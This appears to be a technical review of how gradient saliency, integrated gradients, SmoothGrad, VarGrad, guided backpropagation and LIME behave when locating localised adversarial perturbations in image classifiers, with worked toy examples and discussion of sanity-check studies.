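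Göpfert and colleagues discarded the negative derivatives to match LIME, for which they counted only the superpixels that support the prediction. The match is doubtful because a superpixel with a negative LIME weight counts against the class, whereas a pixel with a negative derivative may support the class by being dark. A targeted attack also darkens exactly those pixel values for which darkening helps the target class, so discarding negative derivatives may remove part of what the test is meant to detect. They also define the map as the derivative of J, the symbol they use for the attack's objective, which makes the meaning of the sign unclear. If J is a loss, a positive derivative means that brightening the pixel makes the target class less likely, the opposite of what it means for a logit.

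When *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) added an absolute value to Grad-CAM, the maps showed silhouettes of conspicuous objects unrelated to the predicted class. However, *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) tried different ways of handling the gradient's sign in five gradient-based methods, and absolute values generally improved their scores more than keeping only positive derivatives did.

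Finally, each pixel has three derivatives and the map needs one number. *There and Back Again* (2020) discusses the sum, the largest absolute value and the norm as ways to combine them. The choice can reverse the order of two pixels, as in this invented example:

| Rule | Pixel A: 0.4, −0.5, 0.1 | Pixel B: 0.6, 0, 0 | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value (Simonyan and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
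| Sum of absolute values | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Euclidean length | 0.65 | 0.6 | A |
| Sum with signs | 0 | 0.6 | B |
| Sum of positive values only (Göpfert and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |

### Sensitivity at the attacked image

Simonyan and colleagues described a large derivative as a sign that a very small change to a pixel would affect the score a lot. A map computed after an attack therefore describes the effect of further changes to the image, or roughly what the attacker would do with one more step. This can differ completely from how much each pixel contributed to the rise in the score during the attack.

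Consider a made-up network with two inputs and the target score

S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the score is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and an attack moves x₂ from 0 to 2 while x₁ stays at 1. The score rises from ReLU(1) − ReLU(−1) = 1 to ReLU(3) − ReLU(1) = 2, and the change in x₂ caused the whole rise. But at the attacked input both ReLUs are active, so the score simplifies to (x₁ + x₂) − (x₂ − x₁) = 2x₁. Its derivative is 2 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, so the saliency map gives all the importance to x₁, which the attack did not change. At the clean input both derivatives were 1, so changing x₂ also doubled the derivative with respect to x₁.

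The score rose only while x₂ was below 1. Above 1, the two ReLUs' responses to x₂ cancel, so the score is flat, or saturated. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) turns this problem into a formal requirement called sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and the network's outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey note that they also violate completeness, because the importance values need not add up to the change in the output.

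Saturation matters more the further the attack goes. Suppose the original class always scores 1.5 and the attacker raises x₂ in steps of 0.4. After two steps x₂ is 0.8 and the target score is 1.8, so the network predicts the target class. If the attacker stops there, both derivatives are still 1 and the map divides the importance equally. An attacker who wants a more confident prediction takes another step, to 1.2, where the derivative for x₂ is zero and the attack can make no further progress. Saturation should therefore affect the map less when a localised attack stops as soon as the prediction changes. Gradient saliency still had the worst mean rank of the three explainers in the test by Göpfert and colleagues, who found this notable because the attack relies on gradients.

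### Noise patches on Inception v3

*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) gave early evidence that gradients can miss an attack on a real network. The paper describes attacks on Inception v3 using visible 42 by 42 pixel squares of noise, which covered about 2% of each 299 by 299 image. The researchers optimised each patch over many images and positions so that it would work almost anywhere. For each of 14 target classes, they made one patch restricted to valid pixel values and another that could take any value. They placed each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 test images, which gave 1,400 image-target pairs for each kind of patch.

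To make each map, they started from the image with the patch and took several gradient steps, changing the whole picture either towards the original class or away from the target class until the error was gone. They added up the absolute values of the steps at each pixel. Then they chose the most active 42 by 42 window in the map, measured either by its largest value or by the sum of its values, and checked whether it overlapped the noise at all.

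| Noise | Direction of the steps | Overlap, by largest value | Overlap, by summed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value | Towards original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Any value | Away from target class | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid pixel range | Towards original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid pixel range | Away from target class | 0.7% | 5.2% |

A window placed at random would do better in six of the eight cases. It has 258 possible positions along each side of the image, and 42 of them overlap a patch in the corner, so it overlaps the noise with probability (42/258)², or about 2.7%. Only the summed values for valid-range noise are better than chance, by a factor of about two.

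Most of the results are probably below chance because the patch is in the corner. The object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the centre, and steps that restore "killer whale" tend to accentuate the whale. A map that always marked the centre and ignored the patch would score 0% here. Activity in the same corner without the patch would be a better comparison than a random window. The percentages for valid-range noise also appear to include failed attacks, since those patches made the target class the top prediction in only 74.1% of attempts on the test images.

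Results varied widely between images. In one, where a patch made the network predict "baseball", there was plenty of gradient activity both inside the patch and on the animal. In another, the network classified a sports car as an iPod with 98% confidence, and the steps that corrected the error hardly changed the patch. Karmon and colleagues used such cases to argue against an earlier suggestion that patches work because they are much more salient to the network than real objects.

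An invisible perturbation differs from these patches in ways that could affect the result. It shifts pixels by a few grey levels, whereas a patch replaces them, and many of the patches contained recognisable features of the target class, such as fur or eyes. The patches also had to keep working when moved. Such a patch probably also keeps working when its own pixels change slightly, in which case the derivatives inside it are small. Noise that Karmon and colleagues optimised for a single image and position was much more fragile, and shifting it by one pixel brought back the original class. A localised attack also optimises its perturbation for one image and position, so the percentages for patches are a poor guide to how well a gradient map would locate that perturbation.

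Saliency maps can also fail to reveal invisible perturbations. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that maps for a clean image and its attacked version looked the same, even though they explained different predicted classes. The only exception was the paper's own modified method.

### Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and VarGrad

Researchers have tried to repair gradient maps by computing derivatives at many images instead of one. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, follows a straight path from a baseline image b to the image x′ and averages the derivatives along it:

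IGᵢ = (x′ᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x′ − b))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output to explain, usually a class probability. 20 to 300 points on the path are normally enough to approximate the integral. The attributions add up to F(x′) − F(b), a property called completeness.

Integrated gradients do not necessarily find the attack. The usual baseline for images is black, which in the two-input network corresponds to a path from (0, 0) to the attacked input (1, 2). Both ReLUs are active along the whole path, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0, as with the plain gradient. If the path starts from the clean input (1, 0) instead, x₁ does not change and gets 0. The derivative for x₂ is 1 on the first half of this path and 0 on the second, so x₂ gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the score.

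Integrated gradients therefore work when the baseline is the clean image, but a person checking a suspicious picture doesn't have that image. If they did, they could find the changed pixels by subtraction, although integrated gradients would also show how much each change mattered. With a black baseline, if an attack raises a pixel value from 200 to 204, the method attributes the effect of the full rise from 0 to 204, even though the attack added only four of those grey levels.

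SmoothGrad addresses a different problem. Smilkov and colleagues observed that derivatives can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and suspected that much of the speckle in gradient maps is meaningless local variation. They averaged the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + gₖ)

Each gₖ is Gaussian noise. A standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave good results, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

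That is noise of roughly 25 to 50 grey levels on the usual scale of 255, much larger than a typical invisible perturbation. Many of the noisy copies may no longer fool the network, and the averaged map would then describe nearby images more than the attacked image itself. Some copies also contain values outside the valid pixel range, which *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies as a source of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps.

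Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for the maps, so they judged them by eye. One criterion was whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This is reasonable for an ordinary photograph, but if an attacker has changed only part of the background, a map that highlights the object would wrongly be judged better than one that highlights the change.

VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives over the noisy copies instead of their average:

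VG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + gₖ)² − SG(x)²

VarGrad measures how much each pixel's derivative varies across noisy copies of the image, so it highlights pixels whose derivatives are unstable. Adding a constant to a derivative leaves its variance unchanged, so the map does not depend on the size of the gradient itself. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), it depends on higher-order derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the input changes.

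These methods can behave differently on the two-input network. With noise of standard deviation 0.4 on both inputs, about 3.9% of the noisy copies have x₂ below x₁. In those copies, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is inactive and both derivatives are 1. In nearly all the others, the derivatives are 2 and 0.

| Method | x₁ (unchanged) | x₂ (attacked) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the attacked input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2 | 0 |
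| Integrated gradients, clean baseline | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| VarGrad | 0.037 | 0.037 |

SmoothGrad gives x₂ almost no saliency. VarGrad highlights x₂ but gives it the same score as x₁, because the derivatives of both inputs change at the same boundary. This tie is specific to the example, since real images have far more inputs and boundaries. Even so, an unstable derivative does not prove that someone changed the pixel.

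### Sparser maps after adversarial training

Gradient maps also depend on how the network was trained. Several studies have found that adversarially trained networks have sparser maps, with most derivatives near zero and the rest concentrated on shapes and contours. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proposed a mathematical explanation in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*.

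By the linear argument for adversarial examples, an attacker who may change each pixel value by at most a small ε can raise an output f by at most about ε·‖∇f‖₁, where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. Training against this attacker therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on that sum, which favours a few large derivatives over many small ones. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same Euclidean length, but their sums are 1 and 1.42. If the attack instead limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the penalty is on the gradient's Euclidean length and is about the same for both gradients.

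Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. As the training data and the hidden layer grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as the data allow. Among such classifiers, this one has the smallest combination of average ‖∇f‖₁ and a measure of complexity. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and it requires weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to shrink in proportion to ε. Its training objective is identical to that of standard adversarial training only for particular loss functions.

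The experiments fit the theory and extend beyond it. Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which for d derivatives is

(√d − ‖∇f‖₁/‖∇f‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖∇f‖₂ is the Euclidean length. The index is 0 if all the derivatives have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is non-zero. For two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training. It also rose with the training ε in much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training against attacks with limited Euclidean length did not raise it, as the theory predicts. Very few derivatives were exactly zero, however; most were just extremely small.

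Explaining an attack involves the gradient for a wrong class, while the theory mainly describes the gradient for the true one. Lunk and colleagues computed maps for two wrong classes, "goldfish" and "tennis ball", on a single photograph of a hummingbird. The adversarially trained networks again gave sparser and more structured maps than the ordinary one. But the photograph had not been attacked, so it had no altered region to find.

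A sparser saliency map does not necessarily locate an attack better. The Hoyer index of sparsity ignores position, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves the index unchanged. In the two-input network, the gradient (2, 0) has the highest possible index, 1, but points to the wrong input. A map that follows an object's contours may help if the attacker changed the object, but it could mislead if the attacker changed the background.

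Sparsity may even be a disadvantage when a test compares explanations of a fixed size. If a map has 500 large values and the test requires 5,000 marked pixels, tiny differences among near-zero derivatives determine the other 4,500. Testing whether adversarial training helps would require attacking the same image regions in ordinary and adversarially trained networks and scoring both sets of maps. The perturbations would still differ, because fooling a robust network takes a larger change.

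## Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation also sends a signal from a class score back to the pixels, but it has a stricter rule at each ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input on the forward pass and g the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. The two rules are

ordinary backpropagation: pass g if z > 0, otherwise pass 0

guided backpropagation: pass g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise pass 0

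An older method, the deconvnet, checks only the sign of g. Guided backpropagation combines its condition with the ordinary one:

| z | g | Ordinary | Deconvnet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation to show what the filters in a network's higher layers respond to, not to find the cause of a particular prediction. The deconvnet failed completely without a record of which position held the largest value at each max-pooling step, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without that record and gave cleaner pictures.

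### What the extra condition removes

In the two-input network from the discussion of gradient saliency, the target score is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the attack moves x₂ from 0 to 2 while x₁ stays at 1. Both ReLUs are active at the attacked input. The first contributes 1 to the gradient for each input. The second receives a gradient of −1, which ordinary backpropagation turns into +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the totals are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1 at the second ReLU, which leaves 1 for each input.

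The attacked input therefore reappears in the guided map, but the map does not distinguish it from the other input. The map is 1 for both inputs before and after the attack, so the attack has not changed the map.

According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, a pixel stands out only if it has a path to the output along which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive. Such a path does not guarantee that the pixel stands out, because the rule adds up all the signals arriving at a ReLU before it checks the sign, and the negative signals may outweigh the positive ones.

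Guided backpropagation discards evidence from units that lower the logit being explained. Suppose a unit detects petals and lowers the "wolf spider" logit. An attack that weakens this unit raises that logit. If the unit is still slightly active afterwards, the plain gradient gives the petal pixels non-zero values. However, the backward signal reaching the unit is negative, and guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the petal pixels' values.

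Reversing the sign of the score only flips the sign of every value in a plain gradient map, but it produces a different guided map, because the rule now keeps the signals it used to drop. In the two-input network, the guided map of −S is −1 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. This matters for the test by Göpfert and colleagues, whose notation leaves open whether they explained a loss or a logit. If they explained a loss, the guided maps would mostly show evidence against the target class.

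### Recovering the image

Guided backpropagation maps often look like neat line drawings of the object. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued that this is because the method partly reconstructs the image, whichever class the map is meant to explain.

Their proof concerns an untrained network with one layer of random convolutional filters, a ReLU and a final layer of random class weights. For one small image patch, ordinary backpropagation adds up the filters that respond to the patch, each multiplied by its class weight. Guided backpropagation does the same but leaves out filters with negative class weights. A filter responds only if its product with the patch is positive, so every filter in the sum points partly in the patch's direction. The other components are random and tend to cancel, so with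 enough filters the guided sum looks like the patch. In the ordinary sum, positive and negative class weights are equally common, so the patch cancels too and only noise remains.

An invented patch of two pixels, (1, 0), shows the difference. Four filters respond to it, and classes A and B have opposite weights:

| Active filter | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | +1 | −1 |
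| (0.9, −0.4) | −1 | +1 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | −1 | +1 |
| (0.4, −0.9) | +1 | −1 |
| **Ordinary sum** | (0, −1.0) | (0, 1.0) |
| **Guided sum** | (1.3, −0.5) | (1.3, 0.5) |

The plain gradient changes sign between the classes and does not reflect the bright pixel. Both guided sums resemble the patch. More filters would make the second number smaller.

The reconstruction works because each filter covers only a few pixels. Nie and colleagues estimated that filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours need at most about a thousand examples for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat. A random network whose hidden units each took the whole picture as input produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller picture, it did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

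Training changes this because the filters no longer point in all directions. Filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues argued that in VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, the remaining picture still hardly depends on the class. They compared two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer, found very similar distributions of incoming weights, and inferred that the guided maps of all the units are nearly the same. This inference is weak because two units can have the same distribution of weights but apply those weights to different features.

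For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the saliency maps for those classes. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also attacked a photograph of a panda with FGSM so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

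This result counts against using guided backpropagation to find an attack, but it comes from one photograph with changes spread over the whole image. The finding on the plain gradient is also in dispute, since *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* reports no visible change in either plain-gradient or guided maps. The same paper found that guided maps for different classes cover nearly the same pixels but differ in their values.

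### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes a different test. If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. The researchers progressively randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 stages, starting at the output and moving towards the image, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

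The paper reports that randomizing the network changed gradient maps but not guided backpropagation maps, however much of the network was randomized. The guided maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. The paper suggests an explanation using a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. In this network, the output's derivative with respect to a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform area, so the derivatives there are equal, but the pattern changes at an edge.

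In another experiment, networks were trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Because the labels had no relation to the images, the networks did no better than chance on new images. The guided backpropagation maps did change this time, but they still gave positive importance to most of a digit, and a person could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

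Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that part of the first result came from a bug in the code, which had kept guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised. With their own code, the maps still stayed identical when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. Nie and colleagues similarly found that randomising all the fully connected layers made almost no difference, but maps from a completely random VGG-16 showed background detail that the trained network had removed. So guided maps depend on the convolutional layers, but hardly at all on the layers that turn features into a class.

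Sixt and colleagues found the same kind of failure in most other methods that modify the backward pass. Several of these, including a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass back only non-negative amounts, weighted by non-negative numbers. Suppose a layer turns the signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). After three such layers, (1, 0) becomes (14, 13) and (0, 1) becomes (13, 14). After rescaling, these two signals are nearly the same, so the map contains almost no information about which class it was meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long enough chain of such layers generally has this effect.

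Guided backpropagation fails in a different way. It keeps the negative weights and removes only negative signals, so the proof does not apply. Sixt and colleagues refer to the image-recovery argument instead. DeepLIFT was the only modified method to pass their tests. It compares the input with a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass.

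Sixt and colleagues suggested three reasons why so few people had noticed. When nobody knows the right explanation, people can easily blame the network for a strange one. The usual test images also contain objects of only one class, so a map that marks the object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain. Finally, ignoring the later layers may not matter for some uses, such as explaining signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local low-level features are enough.

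### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) uses the point about single-object images to criticize the test itself. If a picture contains a single digit, a random network may already highlight the digit, and a correct explanation of the trained network should highlight it too. The two maps are then similar even if the explainer works well.

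They built tasks in which the right answer could not come from the picture alone. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso's class determined the label. They trained a network on such pairs to about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the espresso but not the baboon. With a random network or one without the extra training, both methods marked both photographs.

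This shows that guided maps can reflect training, but locating an attack is harder. The network had learned that baboons never matter, so it could filter them out before the final layers. An attack doesn't change the network's weights, so the map can locate it only if a small perturbation to the image changes the map.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to how the test measures change. Its similarity scores are lowest for unrelated noise, so an explainer that produced a new random image each time would do best on the test. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so the test unfairly favors the plain gradient over a cleaner map.

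Binder and colleagues also argued that a good explanation should partly survive randomisation of the upper layers, because the features below don't change and the strongly active ones usually still dominate the output. If one group of features is ten times as active as another group of the same size, their formula gives only about a 3% chance that random weights make the weaker group contribute more. They concluded that the test can show whether an explainer responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank explainers that do.

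In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) used VGG-16 to test the idea that guided maps survive mainly because of strong activations. They computed guided maps from only the strongest tenth of the active units in a layer, and then from only the weakest tenth. In the higher layers the maps were practically the same, so strong activations cannot be the main reason.

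Their own explanation extends the image-recovery argument. Dropping negative signals pulls the map towards the image at every layer, and random weights do not prevent this as long as they point in all directions equally. To check this, they deleted weights instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and one row and one column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, so the method does respond to some changes in the upper layers.

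In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström et al. (2023) tried to repair the test by proposing two new versions. One averages out noise, and the other avoids similarity scores by measuring how much more complex the explanation becomes after full randomisation. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still gave guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails such checks.

### Why it might still find an attacked region

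Despite this, guided backpropagation had a better mean rank than the plain gradient in the localised test by Göpfert and colleagues. A map that depended only on the original photograph is unlikely to have achieved this on a balanced sample. It would mark the same 1,000 pixels whichever region was attacked, and because the regions do not overlap, each pixel could fall in at most one of them. If most of the pixels fell in one region, the map would do well when that region was attacked and badly otherwise.

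The sample may not have been balanced, though. The test used 608 of the 1,120 attacked images that the 112 photographs could have produced. If attacks succeeded more often on textured objects, which guided maps tend to highlight anyway, the method would score higher without detecting the attack. Comparing the scores with those for maps of the clean originals would settle this, since the clean images contain no attack to detect.

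Göpfert and colleagues offered a different explanation but did not test it. They suggested that guided backpropagation concentrates on the higher-level features a network has learned, while the plain gradient mixes positive and negative contributions. The claim about higher-level features fits poorly with the randomisation results, because the early convolutional layers affect guided maps more than the later ones do.

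The second half is more plausible. A pixel's derivative sums the effects of very many paths through the network, and when the positive and negative effects nearly cancel, the remainder can be close to random. Guided backpropagation drops many of the negative terms, so a pixel on several strong positive paths keeps a high value, as x₂ did in the two-input network.

Two tests on images that had not been attacked give indirect and conflicting evidence about whether guided backpropagation's cleaner maps are better at finding what matters to the network. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked parts of 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. The class probability fell substantially further when the parts were ranked by guided backpropagation than by the plain gradient, which suggests that the cleaner maps may be better. However, Sixt and colleagues cite a test in which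 experimenters removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network, and there guided backpropagation did worse than random choice.

An experimenter could test cancellation directly by applying the guided rule at only some of the ReLUs. Zheng and colleagues did this from the top layer downwards and found that the map became more like the input with each layer added. Measuring the map's overlap with the attacked region at each step would show whether the overlap also rises.

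The perturbation's texture is another possible cause. A localised attack adds near-random noise to its region, with larger steps than an attack on the whole image would need. In a smooth area such as sky, even faint noise can switch early filters on and off, and a method that reproduces local edges and texture may then mark the area whether or not it affected the prediction. The almost unchanged panda map is only weak evidence against this, because the changes to the panda were not concentrated in one place.

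To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could, as a control, add random noise of the same strength to the same region, check that the prediction stays correct, and compute the guided map for the same target class. If the region stands out as clearly as it did after the attack, the method is detecting texture and would also mark harmless film grain.

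## LIME

LIME estimates how important each part of an image is by hiding random parts over many trials and comparing the network's predictions. Unlike the two gradient-based methods, it needs only these predictions, not the network's weights.

### The procedure

Ribeiro and colleagues left some details open, such as which segmentation algorithm to use. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default choices for images:

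1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into d superpixels. The default, quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position, and it produced about 60 segments per ImageNet photograph in their experiments.
2. LIME tosses a fair coin for each segment. The result is a vector z of ones (visible) and zeros (hidden).
3. In a copy of the image, LIME fills every hidden segment with that segment's average colour.
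4. The network classifies the copy, and LIME records the probability y of the class to explain.
5. LIME repeats steps 2 to 4, by default until it has 1,000 copies, and gives each copy a weight π that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
6. LIME fits a linear model that predicts y from z. Each segment gets a coefficient β, and LIME ranks the segments by it, starting with the largest positive one.

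The fitted coefficients are those that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ‖β‖²

where i runs over the copies and j over the segments. This is ordinary least squares with a weight on each copy, plus a penalty on large coefficients that has little effect at the default settings. The original version also made the model sparse. It first chose K segments with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted the model with those segments alone.

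If a fraction v of the segments is visible, the default weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √v)² / (2 · 0.25²))

This gives a weight of 1 to the complete image, 0.50 to a copy with half its segments visible and 0.02 to a copy with a tenth. The weights matter less than expected because, with 60 coin tosses, nearly every copy shows between 30% and 70% of the segments and practically no copies are close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also drew the number of visible segments at random, which produces some nearly complete copies. The default version does not, so it explains a "local" prediction almost entirely from copies with roughly half their segments hidden.

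### The four regions again

In the earlier four-region example, A, B, C and D contribute −2, −1, +1 and +3 to the score of the attacked image (the target class's logit minus the original's), and the attack changed only D. Hiding D removes the perturbation and, if a hidden region contributes nothing, lowers the score from +1 to −2, which restores the original class.

With four regions, there are only 16 possible copies, so the whole explanation is easy to work out. If there are just two classes and all copies have equal weight, a region's coefficient is the target's average probability when the region is visible minus its average probability when the region is hidden.

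| Region | Contribution to the score | Average probability, region visible | Average probability, region hidden | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0.42 | 0.72 | −0.30 |
| B | −1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| C | +1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| D | +3 | 0.83 | 0.32 | +0.51 |

LIME correctly ranks D first and C second. In the harder version of the example, the attack only cancels D's evidence for the original class. Hiding D then changes nothing, so its coefficient is zero and LIME ranks C first.

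Hiding a whole blossom can reveal faint noise inside it, and a formula that Garreau and Mardaoui proved for linear scores helps to explain why. In this formula, a segment's coefficient is a sum over its pixel values. Each value contributes the score's derivative with respect to that value, multiplied by the difference between the value and the fill colour. In an invented example, a segment has 5,000 pixel values whose derivatives all have magnitude 0.01 and random signs. A perturbation that moves every value by 8 grey levels in the most damaging direction adds 5,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 1.6. The segment's natural texture may vary by 40 grey levels, but if it is unrelated to the signs of the derivatives, its effects mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1. Real texture is related to the derivatives, because the network has learned to respond to it, so the gap is smaller in practice.

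The formula also connects LIME to integrated gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui averaged the derivatives along a path from the original image to a copy with each segment filled with its mean colour, then summed the attributions within each segment. On Inception v3, the top five segments from this calculation and from LIME had an average Jaccard index of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for a random choice. LIME therefore behaves a little like integrated gradients with a smoothed copy of the attacked image as the baseline. Like integrated gradients, it is less affected by saturation than a single gradient at the attacked image, which may partly explain why it had the best mean rank in the test by Göpfert and colleagues.

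LIME's coefficients are also additive, so the explanation of a difference between two outputs is the difference between their explanations, apart from sampling noise. An experimenter can therefore explain the target class's logit minus the original class's, so that the explanation includes changes that work by lowering the original class's logit.

### When the cause spans several segments

Garreau and Mardaoui also analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0. If the shape spans p segments, each of them gets roughly 1/2^(p−1), as long as the copies have nearly equal weights. The coefficient halves with each additional segment, even one that contains only a tiny corner of the shape.

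A perturbation that works only when it is intact would behave in the same way. The last two columns of this table follow from the coin tosses:

| Segments the pattern crosses | Coefficient of each | Copies that show the whole pattern | Variation the linear model captures (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 3% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

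If an adversarial pattern fools the network only when all ten of its segments are visible, only about one of LIME's 1,000 copies of the image shows the whole pattern. LIME's coefficients for these segments shrink as the number of segments grows. They shrink at the same rate when any one segment is enough to fool the network, because hiding one then rarely changes the prediction.

Even when segments don't interact, LIME can rank an untouched region above the attacked ones. Suppose the attack in the four-region example spreads its +3 evenly over twelve segments, each of which contributes 0.25 independently. Region C, which the attack never touched, contributes 1 and outranks all twelve. If the same +3 sits in one segment, that segment ranks first. A compact attack therefore suits LIME because the altered area coincides with one of the segments that LIME switches on and off, not because of how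 LIME scores them.

Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of visible or hidden segments can explain why. Faint noise over a whole picture is a similar case. They also suggested reporting how well the linear model fits the network's outputs. A low R² would at least indicate that the segments interact.

### Borders and the number of segments

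In practice, an attacked region seldom coincides with a LIME segment, as in the test by Göpfert and colleagues, which used two segmentations. Because LIME segments the attacked image, the perturbation can also move the segment borders. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise can greatly disturb how superpixels form and so change which areas LIME marks.

If segment borders cut the attacked region into several pieces, its importance is divided among them. If the region is small, it may instead be absorbed into a larger segment. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. The network in the study classified scanned documents, and earlier studies had found that such networks rely on small identification codes printed on the pages. When the segments followed the boxes around the text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents.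 When the same 15 were segmented with SLIC, which groups pixels of similar colour into compact superpixels, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of them, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The comparison treats the first LIME result as the correct answer, so it cannot prove which map is right, but the earlier studies had also shown that accuracy falls when the codes are obscured.

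Regular rectangles, which Hoedt and colleagues tried alongside SLIC, avoid one of these problems, because their borders don't depend on the image and noise cannot move them. Rectangles also gave steadier results in the study by Telnoff and colleagues, who repeated LIME on the same documents with new random copies and compared the rankings of the segments:

| Segmentation | Average rank correlation between runs | R² of the linear model |
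|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The last row suggests that much of the grid's advantage comes from having few segments, since a fine grid was less stable than SLIC. But using few segments also makes the explanation coarse. Each of 16 equal rectangles covers 6.25% of the picture, so if the attacked region covers 2%, even the right rectangle cannot reach a Jaccard index above 0.32.

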